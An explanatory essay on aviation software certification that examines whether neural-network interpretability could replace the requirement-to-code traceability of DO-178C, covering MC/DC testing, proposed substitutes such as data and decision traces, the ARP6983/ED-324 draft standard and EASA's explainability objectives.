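# Whether interpretability could restore code-level traceability for neural networks in certification

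## What tracing requirements to code does in software certification

Certification is how a public authority satisfies itself that a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. In civil aviation, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They certify software only as part of a whole aircraft or engine. Manufacturers usually justify the software by following DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, guidelines that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. DO-178C updates DO-178B, from 1992, without rewriting it, so explanations of the older edition mostly still hold.

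Much of DO-178C depends on traceability, meaning documented links in both directions between each requirement and its design, code and tests. This assumes that someone wrote the code to meet the requirements. In a neural network, a training procedure sets the parameters from examples, and no engineer can point to the requirement that a given parameter serves. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those parameters compute. Whether their results could replace the missing links depends on what the links do for ordinary software.

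The authorities expect more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Engineers assess the worst consequence of a function failing and assign its software a development assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect and the guidelines set no objectives. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counted 66 objectives for level A in DO-178B, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. Regulators also attach probabilities to failures, and a catastrophic one should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. One derivation of the figure takes 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total, and divides the risk among 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft. The levels are hard to relate to these probabilities, because the software objectives all concern correctness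 and higher levels only add more of them. According to Rushby, the question of how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate "has received scant attention".

### The chain from requirement to executable code

Systems engineers first decide what the aircraft must do and allocate part of it to software as system requirements. Software engineers restate that part as high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do. These are usually too coarse to program from, so the engineers refine them into low-level requirements, which DO-178C defines as requirements that a programmer can implement directly "without further information". At the same time, they design the software architecture, which consists of components and the interfaces between them. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that engineers do these two tasks together,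 since they can split a requirement only once they have split the function it describes. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler turns it into executable object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

NASA's software handbook describes two ways to record traces, either as comments in the code or in a matrix running from requirements through design to code. Another page of the handbook describes how engineers fill in the matrix from left to right to trace forward and read it from right to left to trace backward. Some entries have no parent because a design decision can create a requirement that doesn't come from the level above. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must give them to the people who run the safety assessment.

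The last link in the trace, from source code to object code, can be incomplete. One source statement can produce several machine instructions, and *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) cites an estimate that tests which execute every source statement might execute 75% or less of the object code statements. The guidelines already allow compilers to generate object code that does not trace directly to source statements, but for level A software, developers must do additional verification to establish that this code is correct.

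Engineers write test cases from the high-level and low-level requirements, link each case to the requirement it checks, and run the tests. Requirements coverage analysis checks that every requirement has test cases for normal and abnormal inputs. Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code's structure the same tests exercised.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C level by level. At level D, the argument goes from system requirements to high-level requirements and then straight to tests of the executable code. Low-level requirements enter at level C, so the link between a requirement and particular lines of code matters for levels C, B and A.

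### A landing-gear warning from end to end

An invented function is small enough to show whole.

| Step | Identifier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | SYS-7 | The aircraft shall warn the crew when it is near the ground and the landing gear is not down. |
| High-level requirement | HLR-31 | The software shall issue the gear warning when altitude is below 50 ft and the landing gear is not down. |
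| Low-level requirement | LLR-118 | Set `gear_warning` to true if `alt_ft` is less than 50 and `gear_down` is false; otherwise set it to false. |

The programmer writes, in the language Ada:

```
-- [LLR-118]
gear_warning := (alt_ft < 50) and not gear_down;
```

HLR-31 does not specify which variables hold the altitude and the gear position, or what happens to the warning once the gear comes down. LLR-118 specifies both. The trace runs from SYS-7 through HLR-31 and LLR-118 to the assignment, and then to its tests. A reader can also follow it backwards from the comment above the assignment to the reason the aircraft has the warning.

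The assignment contains a decision (an expression that is either true or false) made of two conditions, one about altitude and one about the gear. For level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). This means that every condition and every decision takes both values, and that each condition is shown to change the outcome while the others stay fixed. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so this one needs at least three.

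| Test | Altitude | Gear | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ft | not down | on |
| 2 | 60 ft | not down | off |
| 3 | 40 ft | down | off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the gear. The outcome changes in both pairs. Weaker measures miss some mistakes. Statement coverage, which levels A to C require, needs only test 1, which would still pass if the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and`. Decision coverage, which levels A and B require, needs one true and one false outcome. Tests 1 and 2 satisfy it, but both would still pass if the programmer had left out the gear and written `alt_ft < 50`. Test 3 would catch that mistake. Testing every combination would be stronger than MC/DC, and for two conditions it takes only one more test. But Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software of five level A systems contained two expressions with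 36 or more conditions. Thirty-six conditions have about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC needs 37 tests.

MC/DC can also miss a wrong threshold. If the code had the threshold as 45 ft instead of 50 (`alt_ft < 45`), all three tests would still pass. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below, at and just above a threshold (49, 50 and 51 ft here). This is good practice in requirements-based testing, but MC/DC does not require it.

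Structural coverage also looks for unintended function, behaviour present in the implementation that no requirement asks for. Suppose a programmer had muted the warning during bench tests and left this in:

```
if maint_mode then gear_warning := False; end if;
```

No requirement mentions `maint_mode`, so no test sets it, and every test passes. But the coverage analysis shows that the assignment inside the `if` never ran. The engineers must then find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, the code is dead, or somebody deactivated it on purpose. They are not allowed to write a test from the code just to raise the coverage figure, because that test would only check the code against itself. According to Rushby, MC/DC also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements, because tests written from the requirements can cover the branches of the code only if the requirements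 have nearly the same branching structure.

### Four jobs, and what a trace cannot do

DO-178B allowed an applicant to propose another method of meeting an objective, provided that the method satisfied the objective's intent. Rushby complains that the guidelines seldom state the intent. When Holloway and Graydon wrote DO-178C out as an explicit argument, they too found many steps with no stated reason why the evidence should suffice. The committee that drafted the guidelines agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed on little about why. Anyone who proposes a substitute for the trace therefore has to work out what the trace is for, and the literature supports four purposes.

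1. Showing that something implements every requirement. If no code traces to HLR-31, somebody probably forgot the warning.
2. Showing that nothing is present that no requirement justifies. When engineers cannot trace a piece of code, Aravantinos and Diehl note, they may discover that it is unnecessary or that it adds unwanted behaviour. Tests alone cannot do this job, because nobody writes a test for a function that nobody asked for. This is why the guidelines add structural coverage. The stakes are high, since Rushby observes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than the loss of a function.
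3. Letting a reviewer read the design and judge it. LLR-118 is a sentence that a second engineer can compare with HLR-31 above it and with the code below it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, say that two-way tracing makes development a white-box process, in which engineers can justify each line of code.
4. Locating the effect of a change. The NASA handbook describes the use of traces to determine which design elements, code and tests a modified requirement affects. Raise the threshold in HLR-31 to 100 ft, and the trace leads to one low-level requirement, one assignment and its tests.

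Job 2 is the hardest of the four to do by inspection alone, and the guidelines give it the most machinery.

A trace records a justification but doesn't prove it. The comment `[LLR-118]` could just as easily appear above code that read `alt_ft > 50`. Aravantinos and Diehl call traces a pragmatic stand-in for a proper argument, one that at least makes people think about why the code is there. Reviews and tests have to show that the link is true. A trace also doesn't show whether the requirement is any good. An aircraft descending at 700 ft per minute covers the last 50 ft in about four seconds, probably too little time for a crew to respond to the warning, yet every link and test above would pass. Holloway and Graydon make the general point that DO-178C ensures software correctly implements the requirements it receives, even bad ones, and that safety depends on a separate assessment to supply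 good ones.

### What a neural network is

Unlike the gear warning, some functions can't be fully specified in text. Vidot and colleagues give the example of finding a runway in a camera image. No text can list every way a runway may look in different weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers train a neural network on images, possibly millions of them.

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and puts out numbers, such as the position of the runway's corners. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a simple fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero:

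a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation, which the unit passes to the next layer. Activations change with every input, but weights and biases stay fixed after training.

Developers choose the network's layers, label examples with correct answers, and define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, working out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, making those changes, and repeating this many times. The developers use one held-back set of examples to improve the design and another, at the end, to measure the result. Aravantinos and Diehl remark that developers do not expect a perfect score on this final set, because the functions worth giving to a network are ones that no network performs perfectly.

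A single unit could compute the gear warning. Let x₁ be 1 when altitude is below 50 ft and x₂ be 1 when the gear is not down, with both 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, the activation is above zero only when both inputs are 1. Training could equally produce 0.83, 1.27 and −1.6, which switch the warning on in exactly the same cases. No requirement specifies 0.83, and a comment could explain its purpose only in combination with the other two numbers. A person can still work out from three numbers that the unit computes `and`, but networks that process images commonly have millions of them.

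The program that runs a network is ordinary code, and engineers can trace it as usual. Training changes only the values that this program reads from memory, and those values determine how the network behaves. Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers cannot establish the relationship between requirements and learned parameters, and so cannot use traceability to show that the implementation is complete.

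### Explainability, post-hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability

According to Vidot and colleagues, conventional software needs no separate explanation because requirements and traces together account for every line. For neural networks, regulators have turned to explainability, the capability to give people information they can use about how a system reached its outputs. Vidot and colleagues list the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator as audiences, and a pilot deciding whether to trust an output needs different information from an engineer looking for a fault. Vidot and colleagues also adopt four principles from earlier work by Phillips and colleagues. An explainable system gives a reason for every output, the reason is meaningful to its audience, it matches how the algorithm produced the output, and the system offers no explanation for inputs outside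 the domain it was designed for. The third principle, called faithfulness, bears most directly on traceability, since an explanation can satisfy a pilot completely and still misdescribe the network.

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a finished model's output. A saliency map, for instance, shades the pixels that supposedly counted most towards a runway detection. Such explanations are usually local, meaning they concern one output, while global explanations describe the model's whole behaviour. A trace is global in this sense, because LLR-118 covers every altitude and gear position.

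Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's internal computation. Reading 0.83, 1.27 and −1.6 and concluding that the unit computes `and` is a toy example. Of the three ideas, it comes closest to the trace, because it could give a reviewer a description of the mechanism to compare with a requirement. But it starts from the implementation. The comment above the gear warning records what a programmer meant to write, whereas a claim that some part of a network detects runway edges is a hypothesis about something nobody designed. It needs evidence of faithfulness and of explanation coverage, meaning the share of the network's computation, or of its inputs, that it accounts for. Without evidence of coverage, job 2 remains undone, since an unintended function could be in whatever the explanation leaves out.

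## Where the trace breaks for a trained network, and what has been put in its place

To put a trained network into an aircraft, developers train a model using requirements and examples, then freeze its weights and turn it into software for the aircraft's computer. Engineers can trace the frozen model to that software much as they trace ordinary code, but they cannot trace the requirements to the weights. Most proposals for replacing the trace address that gap.

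Aviation's emerging guidance follows the same division. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the left arm and verification on the right. For machine learning they draw two Vs side by side, forming a W. In the first V, they write requirements for the learned component, collect data, train a model and check its performance. In the second, they implement the frozen model and verify it on the target computer. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an industry paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the W in both EASA's guidance and ARP6983 / ED-324, a draft standard that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. The draft leaves DO-178C unchanged and relies on it for the software in the second V.

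### From the frozen model to embedded code

The two Vs meet at the machine learning model description, a document that records every operation in the network, how data flows between operations, and the trained weights. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, explain that the description leaves out whatever matters only during training, such as the loss. They read the draft standard as setting two objectives for it. Each operation must have one unambiguous definition, and the software on the aircraft must preserve the meaning of the whole model, which they call semantics preservation.

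Preserving the meaning takes work because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a training server and an avionics processor may well use different orders. A description of the computation can give only the mathematics, or it can also specify the number format, the order of every addition and multiplication, and even the hardware unit and rounding rule for each. If it specifies all of these, the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical outputs. This is demanding, so Valot and colleagues work out how much difference the requirements can tolerate.

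Let f(x) be the true value for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the output of the software on the aircraft. Then

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

If the requirement allows a maximum error of 1.0 and the trained model's worst error on the test data is 0.55, the implementation may differ from the trained model by a little under 0.45. Valot and colleagues derive such margins for several measures of error and apply the tightest. For a network that estimates an aircraft's weight, the tightest margin was 0.008. On 4,288 samples, the version running on an avionics processor never differed from the trained model by more than 0.0000007, over 10,000 times less than the margin. Versions that stored numbers as 10-bit or 12-bit integers exceeded the margin.

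This is good evidence for the samples the team compared, but it doesn't prove the margin for every possible input. The team leaves that proof to future work. None of the code generators the team considered could handle the estimator's main type of layer, so the engineers rebuilt it by hand in Scade, a modelling tool for avionics software. A mistake in the rebuilt layer would be an ordinary programming mistake, which a reviewer could find by comparing the Scade model with the model description.

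The same five engineers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, then took a similar network through the whole of the second V in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026). Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, using pessimistic assumptions. The network estimates the weight at take-off from 25 successive readings, half a second apart, of 14 flight parameters such as speed, altitude and engine power. The engineers assume that the function is DAL C.

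They found it unclear how requirements from the first V should connect to DO-178C's high-level requirements, and propose treating the two sets of requirements as the same. A simplified version of their trace looks like this.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement | The average error shall be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. |
| Low-level requirement, algorithm | How the software computes each layer, as a Scade model. |
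| Low-level requirement, parameters | The values of the weights and biases, with a checksum. |
| Code | C code that a qualified generator produces from the Scade model. |
| Data | A binary file that holds the weights. |

The trace breaks between the first row and the third. For the gear warning, an engineer could read HLR-31 and write LLR-118 from it, but nobody can read "below 3%" and write down the weights. A list of weights fits DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements, since a programmer can copy the numbers into a file without further information, but a reviewer who compares the list with the high-level requirement learns nothing from it.

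The high-level requirement is also of a different kind. Valot and colleagues say they cannot specify the expected output for a given input, only statistical expectations over many inputs. For a ten-tonne helicopter, the requirement allows an average error of up to 300 kg. A single weight estimate could be much further out, as the software only has to keep it between the empty weight and the maximum take-off weight.

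The trace works well below the break. The trained model's average error on the test set was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight. The engineers tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight gave the same outputs as the trained model on the test set. The ninth used a processor instruction that combines a multiplication with an addition and so rounds differently. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

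The weights are stored in what DO-178C calls a parameter data item, a separately managed file that influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable code. Valot and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they can retrain the model without changing the code or its documents. But it also means that the code trace covers little of the function. A programmer has to edit the line commented `[LLR-118]` to change when the gear warning sounds, whereas retraining the estimator could change every output without changing any traced line of code.

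### From requirements to weights

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the trace breaks mainly because of the functions people give to networks, and less because of the networks themselves. If engineers could refine "the function shall recognise obstacles in urban context" into an architecture and low-level requirements, they could program the resulting smaller problems by hand and would not need a network. Developers turn to networks when nobody has managed to break the problem down this way. In computer vision, networks that learned better decompositions on their own outperformed decades of hand-designed methods. On this argument, a regulator who asks for low-level requirements for such a function is asking for something nobody has been able to write, which is why developers used a network.

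The argument fits perception better than some other uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that takes too much computation. Because the algorithm gives an answer for any input, engineers can compare the network with it. They still cannot trace the weights, but they know much more precisely what the weights should achieve. The FAA agreed a means of compliance for this function at DAL D.

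For functions without such an algorithm, Aravantinos and Diehl look for substitutes. DO-178C's low-level requirements and architecture together contain enough information for a programmer to write the code. They therefore ask what contains enough information for a training program to produce the network, and arrive at three items:

- the training dataset;
- the network architecture, meaning its layers and connections;
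- the learning configuration, which covers the loss, the training settings, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware used for training.

Together these uniquely determine the trained network. The weight values and the handwritten program that runs the network replace the old source code. The held-back examples serve as the high-level tests, and there are no low-level tests because there are no low-level requirements to test.

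The substitution satisfies the definition literally but loses some of its usefulness. A second engineer can predict what the code will do by reading LLR-118, but nobody can tell from a million images and a learning configuration what the network will do without training and running it.

#### Linking requirements to data

Some of the new links are easy to record, such as the one from a set of weights to the version of the dataset that produced it. Linking the dataset to the high-level requirements is harder. If the function has to work in towns, every image in the dataset shows a town, so every image traces to the same requirement. The trace then can't be used to justify including any particular image.

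Aravantinos and Diehl add a new document, the domain coverage model, between the requirement and the images. It breaks "urban" down into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers trace each image to a part and each part to the requirement. Where the network takes its input directly from sensors, the domain coverage model strongly resembles a description of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions and input ranges in which a learned component has to work. Writing it can expose disagreements, for instance about whether a stretch of motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

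Deciding how finely to divide the domain is hard. If very many images trace to one part, that part is too broad to justify any of them, but if hardly any do, the parts are too narrow and some will stay empty. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few", and they accept that engineers may find the right level only after seeing the data. A requirement that engineers adjust to fit the data is a weaker check on that data than one they wrote beforehand.

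Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, tried a version of this in *Runway Sign Classifier*. They built a system that reads airport signs from a forward-facing camera, and they treat its datasets as high-level requirements. They wrote data requirements for three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, height and sideways offset from the sign. They tagged each image with the conditions it shows, and a tool used the tags to build links in both directions and to chart how many images each requirement had.

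Such a chart would show that nobody had collected any images in fog, the kind of omission that ordinary traces reveal. But the requirements list conditions one at a time, and their categories allow 1,296 combinations. A dataset could therefore satisfy every requirement without containing any foggy dusk scenes from Boston.

A more basic objection came from a reviewer for SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference that rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper. They printed the reviews in an appendix. The reviewer wrote of the domain coverage model that "this does not give any confidence that a trained DNN will fulfill its HLR". (A DNN is a deep neural network, and an HLR is a high-level requirement.) The reviewer is right that the link does not establish this. A trace from an image to "roundabout" shows that the training data included roundabouts. It does not reach the weights, which determine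 whether the network recognises obstacles at roundabouts and what it relies on when it does.

#### Recording the engineers' decisions

That leaves the architecture and the learning configuration, which engineers mostly find by trial and error. Aravantinos and Diehl considered tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but rejected this because nobody could interpret what a single neuron does, so a reviewer would understand neither end of the link. (Researchers have since developed better ways to compute how training data affects a model's behaviour.) They proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead.

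Each new version of the network gets a link to the previous version and to that version's score on an agreed metric. Engineers justify a version by showing that it scored better than the one before. The metric has to suit the function. For example, it might tolerate the network mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian for a car. If engineers change the metric midway, they have to check the whole chain again. A conventional trace only has to justify the final state of the software, not the versions that led to it.

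Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could get around the scheme by handing over the last version and claiming that it was, by luck, the first. An authority could require every chain to begin with a network from an approved list of simple ones, but the developer could then link the simple network straight to the final one, omitting everything in between. The authority could also limit each change, for instance to one added layer. But some networks improve only after several additions, so an honest developer could not show the required improvement at each step. Aravantinos and Diehl leave the problem open, and they note that suppliers may not want to reveal the intermediate versions, which can contain trade secrets.

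The reviewer who objected to the data traces called this part of the proposal excellent. It gives an assessor something to question, much as design reviews do in ordinary projects. It explains why engineers preferred one network to another, but not what either network computes. EASA has moved in a similar direction. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its guidance requires developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from raw data to deployment. Engineers and auditors can then look for the cause of an anomaly in the data or the training run.

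#### Lowering the level that each network must meet

Dmitriev and colleagues also designed their system to need less of the trace. It runs two networks with different architectures, trained by different people on images from different flight simulators. A monitor suppresses the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The team argues that each network then needs only DAL D while the system as a whole keeps DAL C. DO-178C does not call for low-level requirements at DAL D, so the missing link matters much less.

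This is an established technique, and the monitor is ordinary code that engineers can trace. The argument depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The team took sensible steps towards that, such as using separate data, programming languages and hardware. But it chose the overlap threshold so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often both networks are wrong together.

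### Why structural coverage loses its meaning

For ordinary software, structural coverage is the main defence against unintended function. It fails for networks because of how short and uniform the code is. The code for a single unit could look like this in Ada:

```
total := bias;
for i in x'Range loop
   total := total + w(i) * x(i);
end loop;
a := Float'Max (0.0, total);
```

Any input runs every line, and a larger network repeats the same few operations with more numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues state that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage. The helicopter estimator comes close to this. Its code consists of loops with fixed limits and a few branches that clip values to a range, which a handful of inputs would exercise.

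In the earlier example, coverage analysis exposed the leftover `maint_mode` code because one line never ran. The same analysis would not expose unintended behaviour in a neural network. If a runway detector had learned to report a runway whenever a particular painted marking appears, that behaviour would be spread over weights that are used for every image, so the coverage report would look the same with or without it.

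Researchers tried to fix this by measuring coverage of the network's units instead of the code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana defined neuron coverage as the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Others proposed finer versions, some modelled on MC/DC. The gear warning shows why neuron coverage is weak. Test 1 (40 ft, gear not down) activates the single unit that computes `and`, so that one test gives 100% coverage. If training had set the unit's bias to −0.5 instead of −1.5, the unit would compute `or`, and the same test would still give 100%.

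Later studies questioned neuron coverage on larger networks. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and had less natural-looking inputs.

Even a better count would lack the link to requirements that MC/DC provides. When coverage analysis finds a line of code that no test has run, engineers can usually find out which requirement the line serves, but they have no requirement to look up for an inactive unit. A description of what the unit does would give them somewhere to start, and interpretability research would have to supply it.

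### The draft standard and where it stands

SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlines what a new standard would need. A later slide presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), places the break where Aravantinos and Diehl do. People cannot directly understand a model's design or directly trace it to functional needs.

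The draft responds with learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that a trained model performs its intended function. These activities apply to a machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify the results. They then pass the model description to the second V. The slides describe the approach as based on performance, with stated thresholds and accepted error rates. The draft therefore replaces the step from requirements to weights with controls on the process before training and measurements after it.

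The committee has limited the first issue to models that developers train before installation, on labelled examples, and to functions up to DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on guidance for levels A and B, and say that EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels. The draft therefore covers level C, where the missing link starts to matter, but not levels A and B, where the structural coverage requirements are strictest.

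According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The agency wants applicants to write requirements about measurable characteristics, such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them, which would make the evidence more direct. But the FAA also uses "unintended behaviour" for a model's output on inputs outside its operational design domain, whereas in conventional software unintended function can occur on any input. Under the FAA's usage, the detector that responds to a painted marking in clear daylight is making errors within its intended behaviour. Tests would count those errors only if the test images included the marking.

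Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but missed the publication date. In October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

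The delay matters to EASA, which had already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the agency's AI rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was moving toward domain-specific requirements.

### What the replacements do for each job

The replacements only partly help engineers locate the effects of a change. Suppose the airport-sign system must also work in hail. The data trace leads engineers to the weather requirements and shows that they have no images of hail, which is as useful as the trace from HLR-31 to its tests. But after they collect the images and retrain, every weight may be different. The network may now misread signs in rain that it used to read correctly, and no link shows the engineers where to look, so they have to repeat all the performance tests.

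| Job of the trace | From frozen model to code | From requirements to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something implements every requirement | Yes. Each operation in the model description has code. | By measurement only. Tests estimate how often the network is right, and data traces show that examples exist for each stated condition. |
| Show that nothing is present that no requirement justifies | Yes for the code, which reviewers can compare with the model description. | No. A few inputs give full coverage whatever the weights compute. |
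| Let a reviewer read the design and judge it | Yes for the arithmetic. | In part. A reviewer can judge the data requirements and the engineers' decisions, but cannot read the learned computation. |
| Locate the effect of a change | Yes. New weights go into a separate file and leave the code alone. | As far as the data. Retraining can alter every weight. |

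## What EASA asks for under the name of explainability

A reviewer can't learn what a trained network computes from the process controls and performance tests that stand in for the missing trace. EASA's explainability objectives look as though they might provide that information. They appear in Issue 02 of the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which EASA published in March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can also select and carry out actions, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it.

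EASA wrote the concept paper to show applicants, the companies seeking approval, what it will probably expect of them. The paper is not a regulation, but it already has practical effect. When a product has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, EASA can write special conditions for that product, and it has said that it applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through such conditions.

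EASA defines explainability in terms of how an application produces its results, and divides it by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of how the system works internally. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who want explanations suited to their task. If EASA asks for a substitute for code-level traceability, it should be among the development and post-operations objectives.

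### Nine objectives for engineers, authorities and investigators

| Objective | What the applicant does | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | Lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Readers |
| EXP-02 | States what each of them needs explained to support development and learning assurance | Readers |
| EXP-03 | Chooses and documents methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole, for single outputs, or for both | Explanation methods |
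| EXP-04 | Makes the system give a level of confidence with its output | Confidence |
| EXP-05 | Makes the system check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Monitoring |
| EXP-06 | Makes the system check that its outputs stay within stated performance limits | Monitoring |
| EXP-07 | Makes the system check that the level of confidence is acceptable | Monitoring |
| EXP-08 | Adds the results of these checks to the recorded data | Recording |
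| EXP-09 | Provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Recording |

EXP-03 is the only one of the nine objectives under which an applicant might have to look inside the model. EXP-01 and EXP-02 require documentation that prepares for it. The other six concern confidence, monitoring and recording, and an applicant could meet them all without anyone understanding how the model works.

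Under the wording of EXP-02, applicants only have to describe needs. EASA says more in the "anticipated means of compliance", which is how it expects applicants to satisfy an objective. There it says that explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias that remains in the model, and show the absence of unintended behaviours. No replacement for the trace has yet shown that absence for a network's weights. EASA does not say how much evidence would be enough.

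EXP-03 allows methods that explain the whole model "and/or" single outputs, so an applicant may document only methods that explain one output at a time. Such methods can help a pilot understand a particular warning, but they are poorly suited to finding unintended behaviour, because engineers who have explained 500 outputs still don't know what the network will do with the next image. To achieve the goal of EXP-02, an applicant needs a method that covers the whole model, but EXP-03 doesn't require one.

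#### The methods EASA names

All of EASA's example methods apply mainly to convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights (filters) across them. To study the whole model, engineers can draw the filters, look for the images that activate a unit most strongly, or generate artificial images to probe the network. To study one output, they can draw a saliency map, display the activations, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input (local approximation).

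EASA took this list from a project it ran between July 2020 and May 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. The project used a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as surveying existing methods, then identifying gaps in learning assurance that they could fill, "if any". It also warns that different groups give "explainability" and "interpretability" different and sometimes conflicting meanings.

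The list carries little regulatory weight. EASA calls it illustrative and expects research and standards to change it. It is also dated, since the project ended in May 2021.

#### How the objectives would handle a hidden fault

The runway detector that responds to a painted marking could report a false runway if a car park near an airport had such a marking. If an aircraft flies past on a clear day, with the weather, distance and lighting all within the ODD, the check under EXP-05 passes. The check under EXP-06 also passes if the false runway has a believable size and position. If every training image with the marking also contained a runway, the network may well report high confidence, in which case the check under EXP-07 passes too. The recorder stores the image and the false report, as EXP-08 and EXP-09 require, and engineers can study them afterwards.

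Finding the fault before approval depends on EXP-03. A saliency map could reveal the fault by highlighting the marking instead of the runway edges, but only if the engineers ran the method on an image containing the marking and somebody noticed. If they had such an image and already suspected the marking, they could have tested the network on pictures of markings without runways and would not have needed an explanation.

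#### The detail is in the recording

The nine objectives come with seven anticipated means of compliance, five of which concern EXP-09. EASA distinguishes three uses for the recordings. Operators use them to monitor the safety of daily flights, and designers use them to notice when inputs in service drift from the ones they assumed. Accident investigators use them to reconstruct what happened, so the data must show the sequence of inputs and outputs before the accident, any breakdown in communication between the system and its user, and any unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the event. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in memory that can survive a crash.

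EASA does not ask for recordings of the network's activations. Investigators can do without them if they have the inputs and an exact copy of the software, because they can run the network again and recompute every activation. But they would then have millions of numbers and no explanation of what any of them is for. An investigator who replayed the gear warning would reach the line commented `[LLR-118]` and could trace it to the requirement behind it.

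### Assurance first, explanation second

EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour, and says that without this confidence explainability is "impractical". With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the gear warning's code against LLR-118 and gain some confidence before anyone runs a test. For a learned model, EASA wants the confidence to come from controls on data and training and from measured performance, with explanations supporting that evidence. Putting confidence before explanation is sensible in one respect, because a clear explanation of a network that fails on new images would not make the network any safer. It also means that EASA does not expect explanations alone to justify approval.

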